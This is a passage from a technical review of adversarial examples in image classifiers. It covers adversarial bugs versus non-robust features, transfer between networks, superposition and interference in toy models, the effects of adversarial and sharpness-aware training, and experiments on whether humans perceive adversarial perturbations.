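Adversarial bugs thus exist for almost every photograph, within the same size limit as an ordinary attack. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and added that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the trend line from the five-architecture test, because its perturbations don't transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them. They saw this as further evidence of the link between transfer and predictive patterns.

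The 2.5% and 2.8% accuracies are below the 10% expected from random guessing, possibly because of the added term. That term makes the other networks more confident in the correct class, so it may add faint patterns of that class to an image that carries the wrong label. A new network would then learn to associate those patterns with the wrong label. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class no longer predicts the label. With random labels, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.3% accuracy for non-transferring perturbations, against 62.0% for ordinary ones. The non-transferring perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing that helps on new photographs.

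Nakkiran's results for the ordinary ℓ∞ attack also weaken an earlier argument. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the fixed-label network was more accurate against the true labels than against the shifted ones, and took this as a sign that the perturbations contain many predictive patterns. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, accuracy was lower against the true labels (23.7%) than against the shifted ones (40.4%). How much a new network relies on the faint patterns rather than the visible image depends on the attack.

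### A score for each adversarial example

Nakkiran compared two ways of attacking. Crawford and colleagues wanted to sort the examples that a single ordinary attack produces. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. Call this average F. If an attack turns a photograph x of class y into an image x′ that the attacked network assigns to class t, its score is

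JS_Δ = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / ρ(y, t)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions p and q. It is usually defined through their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ) )

The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. The divisor ρ(y, t) is the average distance between F's outputs for two unaltered photographs, one from each class. Without it, scores would depend on the networks' general confidence. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the ensemble's output as much as swapping a cat picture for a dog picture would. A score near 0 indicates an adversarial bug.

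Crawford and colleagues report the share of examples that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which are strict cutoffs. Suppose the ensemble normally assigns cats and dogs a 99% probability of being the correct class, and a perturbation lowers this to 95% for one cat, with the rest going to "dog". The score is already about 0.11, above all three cutoffs, even though the ensemble still classifies the cat correctly.

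To check that transfer reflects a real difference between perturbations, researchers compared ordinary adversarial examples with non-transferring ones built by Nakkiran's method. They applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds. A network trained with these changes should rely on patterns that survive them. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

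The contrast is very large, though it may exaggerate how fragile bugs are in general. Nakkiran's method has to fool one network without fooling ten others, which could confine it to unusually narrow regions of input space. Bugs that an ordinary attack finds may be less fragile.

### How the share of bugs changes with the budget

The main results are for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The three rows of scores include only successful attacks.

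| Budget (ℓ∞) | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Share scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Share scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Under the loosest cutoff for what counts as a bug, most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than predictive patterns, and that gradient-based attacks switch to predictive patterns once the budget is large enough.

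The percentages fall partly because more attacks succeed as the budget grows. The network labels 94.1% of unaltered photographs correctly, so bugs account for new errors on roughly 18% of all test photographs at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them for 98.6% of images. The table's figure of 0.2% at that budget describes only what a standard attack produces.

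Some of the low scores at small budgets may also come from perturbations that follow a shared pattern but are too small to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image of a digit has to move before a network's label changes. In the attack's direction, the distance averaged 1.64, and the distance for a second network differed by about 0.32. A perturbation that only just fools the first network can therefore be too small to fool the second, even if both respond to the same pattern.

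The score can miss this because probabilities barely change when a network is very confident. Suppose the ensemble's raw score for "cat" is 12 higher than its score for "dog", and a perturbation cuts that lead to 6. The probability of "cat" falls only from 99.999% to 99.75%, which gives a score of about 0.03. The perturbation therefore counts as a bug under the 0.05 cutoff, even though it has moved the ensemble halfway to the wrong answer. Enlarging the same perturbation and testing the ensemble again would help separate the two cases.

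### Training methods that remove bugs or leave them

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around a few adversarial examples. It formed a narrow dip around the bugs, while around high-scoring examples it curved about as gently as around ordinary photographs. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even if the weights change slightly:

min over w of E[ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

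Here w stands for the network's weights and v for a small change to them. Adversarial training has the same form but changes the input instead of the weights. The table gives the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.10 under four kinds of training on CIFAR-10. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary | Sharpness-aware | Ordinary, on the robust set | Adversarial |
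|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of bugs at 1/255 and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

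Researchers had earlier proposed that sharpness-aware training, like adversarial training, teaches a network more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues used the ensemble's gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changed predictive patterns enough to fool the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, this perturbation averaged 0.013 per colour value (about 3/255) with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the predictive patterns as fragile as they are with ordinary training.

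This is the study's best evidence that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses, because a single intervention affects only one of them. It is not quite conclusive, since sharpness-aware training might also make networks from different seeds more alike. Some flaws would then stop counting as bugs because all the networks had them.

Crawford and colleagues also used the robust set, the images that Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt from a robust network's activations. At ε = 8/255, a network trained normally on this set had 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had taken the weak robustness of such networks as a sign that some of the vulnerability comes from the model and not the data. Only 9.6% of successful attacks at this budget scored below 0.10, whereas most should have low scores if bugs caused the gap.

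Crawford and colleagues then used this network's activations to rebuild the images again. The new images looked like the unrelated photographs that the optimization started from, as the images in the non-robust set do. The researchers conclude that the robust set still contains non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. The comparison networks were apparently trained on the robust set too, so the rebuilding procedure could have introduced some of the patterns they share. Either way, the robust set does not contain only robust features.

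### Flaws that several networks could share

The score assumes that networks from different seeds agree only about patterns in the data. But the four networks also share an architecture, a training procedure and a set of 50,000 photographs. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks from different seeds learn similar decision boundaries, which supports the claim that the networks agree but does not explain why. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

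*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training, and that an efficient algorithm can find them. This vulnerability alone does not make perturbations transfer, since two random networks need not be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

A shared architecture could make the perturbations more alike. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) traces the fine-grained look of many perturbations to the small filters in convolutional networks. Using larger filters, or vision transformers, which have no convolutions, reduced this bias but not the overall vulnerability. Four ResNets could therefore all be sensitive to the same fine-grained noise, and the noise would be scored as a pattern in the data. Alternatively,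 the noise might predict the label, and convolutional networks might be the ones that learn it. Engstrom and colleagues allowed for this in 2019, saying that only certain architectures may be able to learn some non-robust features.

Li and colleagues provided evidence in 2023 that architecture matters less than the training method. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, even when both were ResNet-50s. A flaw built into the ResNet-50 architecture should have appeared in both. But all three architectures were convolutional, so the result does not rule out a flaw common to convolutional networks.

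In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations transfer to a very different kind of model. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images to fool a convolutional network, then gave them to simple classifiers that use only hand-designed counts of edge directions. Accuracy fell by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. Flaws of convolutional networks can't fully explain that drop, but the test is weak. The classifiers had trained on the original versions of the same images, so part of the drop may come from losing the advantage of memorization. Scrambled edges would also lower accuracy, even if the perturbations contained no pattern of the wrong class. The paper also cites earlier work in which adversarial examples transferred only weakly from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

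Networks trained on the same photographs could also share weaknesses that come from quirks of that sample. In Nakkiran's example with black and white squares, wrong labels made a network fragile, and a second network that memorized the same wrong labels might be fragile in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which suggests that shared training examples don't fully explain transfer. An ensemble of networks with different architectures, trained on different photographs, would be a better control than one whose networks differ only in their random seed.

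A perturbation can also fail to transfer when it changes a real pattern in the data. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in pictures of 3s and 7s, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels then predicts the digit perfectly. A linear model cannot use a product, so it kept using the shapes of the digits, while a quadratic model learned the product. Both models were easy to fool, but neither model's perturbation worked on the other. A researcher who relied on transfer alone would have mistaken the product for a bug, even though it predicts the digit perfectly.

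### Interpreting one network's adversarial example

A single network is not enough to determine whether an adversarial example exploits a bug or a predictive pattern. An attacker can usually produce either kind for the same photograph and network, within the same perturbation budget, and both change the label. Someone who treats the perturbation as a picture of what the network has learned about planes may be looking at a flaw that would disappear if the network were retrained with a different random seed.

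Testing the perturbation on other networks makes the inference safer, especially if they differ in architecture and training data. If only one network is available, the interpreter can apply the flips and crops used in training to the perturbed input and check whether the network still gives the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues mention this test as an alternative to their score, but it works only if training included such changes, and the result depends on how strong those changes were.

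Transfer also provides little information about a network's internal directions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first computes activations φ(x) and the output w · φ(x). The second uses activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But a change δ to the activations adds w · δ to the first output and w · Qδ to the second. If Q is a random rotation and there are 512 activations, the best activation attack on the first network has on average about 3.5% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to move the output in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

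The same contrast appeared in ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, but activation perturbations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. Two networks can therefore respond to the same pattern in an image but represent it along unrelated directions, so an interpreter has to locate those directions in each network separately.

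## Small networks whose features are known in advance

Several researchers have studied small networks trained on artificial data because they can choose the features themselves and read the directions that encode them from the weights. This lets them check the interference account by calculation. In a network trained on photographs, the features and their directions aren't known beforehand and have to be estimated, and errors in the estimate carry over into any conclusion about whether an attack exploits those features.

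### Overlapping directions

Suppose a layer stores each feature i by adding a vector vᵢ of length 1, multiplied by the feature's activation aᵢ. The layer's activations are then

h = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

To recover feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the activation that the next layer needs, and the sum is interference. Each other active feature adds its activation times the overlap between the two features' directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Directions at right angles don't interfere, but m dimensions can hold only m directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network in superposition always has some interference.

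In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When most features were zero on any one input, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference stays small because few of them are nonzero at once. The output units can also remove much of the remaining interference by subtracting a small amount from each estimate and replacing negative results with zero.

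The same paper was the first to link superposition to adversarial examples. The weights connecting the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and more like (1, e, −e, e, …) with it, where e is a small overlap. An attacker can therefore combine many small changes to the other inputs to change that output. With attacks a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

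Elhage and colleagues noted that more data may not remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. The weakness differs in that respect from the bugs in Nakkiran's black and white squares, which came from wrong labels. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because convincing explanations that did not involve it already existed.

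### The best perturbation between two classes

Stevinson and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applied the idea to classification. Each of their artificial inputs is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, and each number counts as evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they can recompute it after an attack. The network maps the input x to a small number of activations, h = Wₑx. It then gives each class c the score z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the direction along which it measures evidence for that class.

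An attacker who wants to change the label from j to k has to raise the margin z_k − z_j. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the activations by Wₑδ, and therefore changes the margin by

(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = [Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)] · δ

The expression in square brackets is a fixed vector. Among perturbations of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as this vector has the largest dot product with it. The best perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of ε is therefore

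δ* = ε · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖

Input i changes in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction in which that input moves the activations. In the trained networks, vᵢ was nearly parallel to the readout direction of the class that input i supports. An input therefore rises if its class overlaps more with class k than with class j, and falls if it overlaps less.

Five classes in two dimensions make a simple example. Give each class one input, and space the class directions 72° apart around a circle in the order 1 to 5. Neighbouring classes then have an overlap of 0.31, and classes that are not neighbours have an overlap of −0.81. The best perturbation for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the inputs in these proportions:

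| Input | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Change | Share of the gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for class 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 14% |
| Evidence for class 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 14% |
| Evidence for class 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 | 36% |
| Evidence for class 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0% |
| Evidence for class 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 | 36% |

Each input's share of the gain is the square of its change divided by the sum of the squared changes. Inputs 3 and 5 are evidence for neither class, but 72% of the gain comes through them.

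Suppose the original input is (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which clearly belongs to class 1. A perturbation of length 0.22 turns it into about (0.82, 0.38, 0.43, 0.30, 0.17), where the network scores classes 1 and 2 equally. Any further push changes its label to class 2, although the evidence for class 1 is still almost twice that for any other class. A network with five dimensions could give each class its own direction at right angles to the rest. Its label would not change until the first two inputs both reached 0.6, which takes a perturbation of length 0.42. The network would make no error, because the correct answer changes at the same point.

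Raising input 3 helps the attacker because it lowers the score of class 1 by more than twice as much as it raises the score of class 2. Reading the perturbation as "class 2 evidence" would wrongly suggest that the network recognizes class 2 mainly by input 3. An input that contains only evidence for class 3 gets a score of 1 for class 3 and 0.31 for class 2, so the network labels it correctly. The perturbation's zero for input 4 is also misleading, because that input strongly affects the score of class 2. Changing it gains the attacker nothing because it affects the score of class 1 equally.

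The perturbation also depends on the starting class. An attack that turns class 3 into class 2 lowers input 3, because input 3 is now evidence for the starting class. Averaging the best perturbations towards class 2 over all four starting classes gives changes in the proportions 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Input 2 now changes the most, as it should. In this network, an investigator could learn what counts as evidence for class 2 from many attacks, but a single attack would mislead them.

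The formula has two limits. It covers only two classes at a time, and the perturbation may push the input into a third class first. For example, a push from class 4 towards class 2 first makes the network answer 3, whose direction lies between the other two. Also, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. It holds for any linear network of this form, including one whose class directions are all at right angles. In such a network, the best perturbation changes only the inputs for the two classes involved. To test the interference account, researchers have to vary the amount of superposition and see how the attacks change.

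### Attacks on the trained toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues first compared the perturbations projected gradient descent found with those the formula predicts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations averaged 0.

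The network is linear, so the formula gives the best possible attack on a pair of classes, and a good optimizer should come close to it. This makes the match less surprising. Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and obtained a similarity of 1.00 in all three settings. They attribute the difference from the original results to letting each attack continue after the label changed, whereas the original attacks stopped at that point. They also drew random perturbations and kept only those that changed the label. These had average similarities to the predicted attack of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three settings. Any successful perturbation would therefore show part of the agreement, especially in two dimensions.

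Removing superposition is a stronger test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

They then added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the networks still labelled correctly under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, in the original study and in the replication.

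| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The original first row includes an accuracy of 92.0%, which seems to conflict with the absence of successful attacks. The missing 8% may be inputs that the network already got wrong, or inputs whose correct class changed, neither of which counts as a successful attack. The replication suggests that its two-dimensional networks were more robust because they were trained for longer, and it attributes most of the lower five-dimensional figures to a stronger attack. The original paper describes an attack with several restarts, but its released code did not include the restarts.

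Adding classes also makes the task harder, because each input has more rival labels, but the table suggests that this is not the main reason for the decline. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%.

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

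### Why the same attack can work on several networks

The best perturbation depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Two networks that arrange their features in the same way therefore have the same best perturbation, even if one network's directions are rotated relative to the other's, as in the example by Gupta and colleagues.

Whether two training runs reach the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of input and compared 45 pairs of networks for each. When all inputs varied independently, the class directions ended up in a different order in each run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, this fixed the order of the directions, and 98% transferred.

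The replication found the same ranking, though with different percentages for the two correlated kinds. Stevinson and colleagues expected features that are often active together to move towards right angles to each other, because this reduces their interference. In the replication, however, such features stayed near right angles only when the network had dimensions to spare. When dimensions were scarce, they moved towards each other until they shared nearly the same direction.

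These results make it harder to use transfer to tell bugs from predictive patterns. Almost all attacks on networks trained with independent inputs would count as adversarial bugs because they fail on other networks, while nearly all attacks in the ring setting would count as exploiting a shared pattern, even though both exploit overlapping directions. A low transfer rate can mean that the networks have the same features arranged differently, rather than that one of them has an isolated flaw.

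### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the account extends to photographs by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with an extra m-dimensional layer just before the ten class scores. The readout directions w_c are again visible in the weights, although many nonlinear layers now separate this layer from the pixels.

For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they calculated two lists with one number per class. The first uses gradients with respect to the pixels to measure how strongly the perturbation pushes each class's score. The second gives the interference predicted from the last layer's weights, which is w_c · (w_t − w_s) for each class c. They left out the source and target classes, whose values would agree by construction. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered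 the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

| Dimensions before the class scores | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The effect is strongest in the network with the worst ordinary accuracy, 58.7%. A poor classifier might be fragile for reasons unrelated to interference, and Stevinson and colleagues address this in two ways. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, which kept 94.5% accuracy with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten. The correlation still fell, from 0.80 to 0.33. They also tested the transformers on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. Accuracy on these images fell from 77.2% with ten dimensions to 50.2% with two, in line with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack was low throughout, at 13.8% with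 ten dimensions and 11.5% with two. They argue that accuracy on damaged images and accuracy under attack should have fallen together if the narrow layer just made the network worse at everything.

The ResNet-50 result addresses the concern about accuracy, but the correlation is partly due to geometry. To a first approximation, each list comes from projecting a vector onto the same class directions. For one list, that vector is the movement of the activations during the attack, and for the other it is w_t − w_s. In two dimensions, any movement that favours the target over the source must lie within 90° of w_t − w_s. If the ten classes were evenly spaced, a random movement within that range would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The observed 0.89 is higher than this, which is the appropriate baseline instead of 0.

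The nearly flat accuracy under attack is also evidence against the interference account. Widening the last layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. So although interference in that layer affects which other classes an attack disturbs, it can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Earlier layers may contain superposed features that an attacker can exploit. Testing this would require finding those features first, a step the artificial task was designed to avoid.

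The same pattern can appear without an inserted layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to concentrate a network's activations in fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores. The number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

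The result was different for a transformer already trained on millions of other images. After further training on CIFAR-10 with the narrow layer, its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were about evenly spaced but in a different order in each run. Shared geometry in the last layer would therefore not explain why attacks transfer between networks like these. The consistent arrangement in the weaker networks seems to come from classes they distinguish poorly, such as cats and dogs.

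### What adversarial training does to the number of features

If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might make them store fewer features. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly in 2022. Adversarial training did reduce superposition in their toy networks, but eliminating it required training on attacks 80% as large as the input.

In 2025, Gorton and Lewis studied the relationship in both directions, using toy networks that reconstruct 100 features from 20 dimensions. They varied how sparse the features were to change how many the network stored. Under the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had used, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension (a correlation of about 0.99). Under a gradient attack, it also rose overall but dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, probably because raising one feature in a pair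 lowers the reading of the other, and the output unit replaces negative readings with zero.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition. Adversarial training avoids the problem because the data can stay the same. Gorton and Lewis found that it lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, and that average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. Many robust networks also withstood attacks better than their number of features would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

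In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated which features adversarial training removes. Of the 100 features in this experiment, 30 were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which the paper calls non-robust. The experiment's design made this result likely, so it gives only limited support for a connection between the two accounts. An attack a tenth as long as the average input has a length of about 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature, and ignoring a weak feature barely reduces a network's reconstruction accuracy. The weak features also predict no label, so they do not meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features.

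The true features of a larger network are unknown, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of many. They trained the autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18 models that adversarial training had made robust to different degrees. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, a robust model's activations might vary in simpler ways even if its features overlap just as much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also warns that nobody has tested what else could affect this measure.

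They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on ordinary and attacked images, since an attack that exploits interference should activate more of them. In September 2025 they corrected the figure for this comparison because a plotting bug had exaggerated the difference. In the corrected figure, projected gradient descent raises the count by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 in the earlier layers and by a factor of 2.8 in the last stage, from 126 to 351. A single-step attack raises the last-stage count only to 128. The large increase is consistent with interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input, and the comparison does not include random noise of the same size.

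Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They also train a sparse autoencoder, then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, where this measure could be checked against the weights, the correlation was 0.94.

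Adversarial training sometimes raised the number of effective features and sometimes lowered it. In networks that distinguished two classes of small greyscale images, the number rose to as much as twice its original value, but with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition only when the task is demanding for the network's capacity, and that a network with capacity to spare adds features as it becomes more robust.

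The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it seems. They used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are much more demanding for a ResNet18 than the ten in CIFAR-10, so their models may have lacked capacity. The two measures also differ, since one is the error of an autoencoder and the other is how evenly activation is spread over its features. Neither measures the overlap between directions. A network could double its effective features from a quarter of the number of neurons to half and still have room to keep them all at right angles.

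The results of Bereska and colleagues are therefore evidence against the claim that a robust network must have fewer features. They provide less evidence about whether attacks exploit interference. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks under the same settings.

The autoencoder result also holds in a small language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens. Adversarial training cut the rise in loss under attack from 1.64 to 0.36, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error was only 2.65% lower for the robust model. If this error is a good proxy for superposition, a large gain in robustness came with a very small reduction in superposition.

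### Fragility in the data and fragility in the network

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data, so a non-robust pattern is fragile in any network that uses it. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute it to how the network represents the feature. The same feature can therefore be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

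Each kind of fragility can occur without the other. In the 1,000-input example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier needs to store only one feature, the average of the weak inputs. It is vulnerable because that average is fragile, and extra dimensions would not help. In the five-class example, the rule that determines the correct class is robust, and the network is vulnerable only because it has two dimensions instead of five.

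The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not distinguish these cases. In the five-class network, the margin between classes 2 and 1 is a function of the input that predicts which of the two classes is correct, and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it would count as a useful, non-robust feature. But most of its fragility comes from inputs 3 and 5, which carry no information about the choice between classes 1 and 2 when the inputs vary independently. The margin is therefore a mixture of the kind Goh described, with a useful part and a separate fragile part. Superposition can lead networks to learn such mixtures without being designed to.

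In networks trained on photographs, one perturbation could involve both kinds of fragility. A network may learn many faint patterns that predict the label and store them along overlapping directions. An attack would then reverse some patterns directly and affect others through interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why a new network can learn correct classes from mislabelled perturbations. The averages in the five-class example show how that could work if the starting classes vary.

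Correlated data make the two accounts still harder to separate. In the ring setting, evidence for class 3 often occurs with evidence for its neighbour, class 2. If the network represents the two in nearby directions, an attack towards class 2 will also raise the input for class 3. In ordinary data, that input makes class 2 more likely than class 1, even though the labelling rule does not count it as evidence for class 2. The overlap that the attacker exploits then also reflects a real pattern in the data.

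## Whether people can see the patterns that fool models

Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial examples exploit features that people do not use. Experiments on networks cannot test whether people use these features, so since 2018 several teams have shown adversarial images to human observers. The results depend on the size of the perturbation, the viewing time and the answer choices.

### Brief glimpses of perturbed photographs

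A person looking at an adversarial example usually names the original object. The added pattern may have no effect on human vision, or it may have an effect that the object outweighs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues weakened the object's influence by showing each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white squares. Their 38 participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

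The perturbations came from an attack on ten convolutional networks at once. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, four times the usual limit of 8 for CIFAR-10. People could see these perturbations, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original object.

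As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the photograph. The flipped version changed the predictions of two networks that weren't used to make the perturbations on fewer than 1.5% of images, against at least 57% for the original. It also had less effect on people. The original perturbation made 22 of the 35 participants who saw cats and dogs less accurate than the flipped one did, as well as 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points. Its participant counts are identical to those above, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data and not a replication.

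Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which neither answer was right, to test whether the perturbations caused errors only by hiding useful features, such as a cat's ears. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the target class significantly more than half the time. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat", so the perturbations must have contained some information about the target class that people could use.

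### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not use it to choose between them. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average rate at which participants chose the version that the networks favoured. Guessing again gives 50%.

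| The two versions | Participants | Choices that matched the networks |
|---|---|---|
| One made more like its own class, one made less like it | 389 | 53–55% |
| One perturbed towards a wrong class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Each perturbed towards a different wrong class | 389 | 55–57% |

The last comparison is the most convincing. People might be asked in some trials which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, and in others which looks more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, whereas people who were only picking the sharper or less distorted picture would have chosen the same one both times.

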